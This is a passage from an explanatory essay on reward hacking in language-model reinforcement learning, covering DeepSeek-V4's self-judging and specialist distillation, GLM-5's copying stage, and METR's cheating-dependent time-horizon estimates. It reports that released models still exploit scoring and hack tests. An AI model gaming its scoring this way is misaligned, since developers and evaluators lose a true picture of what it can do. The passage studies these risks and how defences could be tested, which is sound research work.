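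DeepSeek has stopped using conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the policy itself as a judge that follows written scoring criteria. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek argues that the judge can then draw on the model's full reasoning ability, and that this makes the scoring "highly robust" with only a small set of human annotations.

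A judge that improves with the policy is less likely to fall behind it than a fixed reward model is. But when one network both writes and scores an answer, the same misconceptions can affect both roles, which may have contributed to the falling accuracy in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't compare it with a separate judge, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

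KL divergence still has a role in DeepSeek's final training stage, but as a way to copy other models. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, for example in mathematics and coding, and then trains one student to match them by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where π is the student, the π with subscript Eᵢ are the specialists and the wᵢ are their weights. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a model from *before* reinforcement learning. This objective pulls the student towards models that have already been through it, including any exploits they learned. In the three-answer example, a student that perfectly matched a specialist trained at β = 1 would give the exploit 93% of the time.

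DeepSeek intends the student model to follow the specialist relevant to each prompt, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem, so the other specialists offer little protection against that specialist's exploits. If several specialists had equal influence on every prompt, the student would favour answers to which all of them assigned high probability, which would work somewhat like an ensemble. The final training stage in *GLM-5* also copies earlier trained versions of the model, to recover skills lost during training, and carries the same risk of copying their exploits.

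### Hacking in released models

Current models still exploit the way they are scored. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, ranging from 11.3 hours when cheated tasks counted as failures to more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

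DeepSeek V4 Pro's "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and Qwen3.5-27B's hacks of deliberately wrong tests are further examples.

Cheating during an evaluation doesn't show that a particular defence failed, because it doesn't show what the model was rewarded for in training or whether the developer used a KL penalty, reward clipping or a reward-model ensemble. A model might also cheat because the task is impossible or the instructions are ambiguous. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have learned its answer from a similar checker or taken the request too literally.

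Comparing successive models from one developer doesn't solve the problem, because so much changes between them. The Olmo team lists seven changes to standard GRPO, including the removal of the KL penalty. For V4, DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with training the model to copy specialists, and used its own model as the judge. If V4 turned out to hack less than its predecessor, any of the changes could be responsible, as could better training data or a more secure test environment.

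Published recipes also probably understate how often hacking occurs during development. A team that notices an exploit can fix the reward and restart the run, and may then report only the version that worked. If that version shows no hacking, this doesn't mean the KL penalty was unnecessary, because the change to the reward may have prevented the hacking.

To isolate the effect of a defence, a developer would have to run the same training with and without it, then score both models with a check that was not used to train either. The comparison in *TMax* comes closest to this, but Lambert reports effects on collapse and reward, not on hacking.
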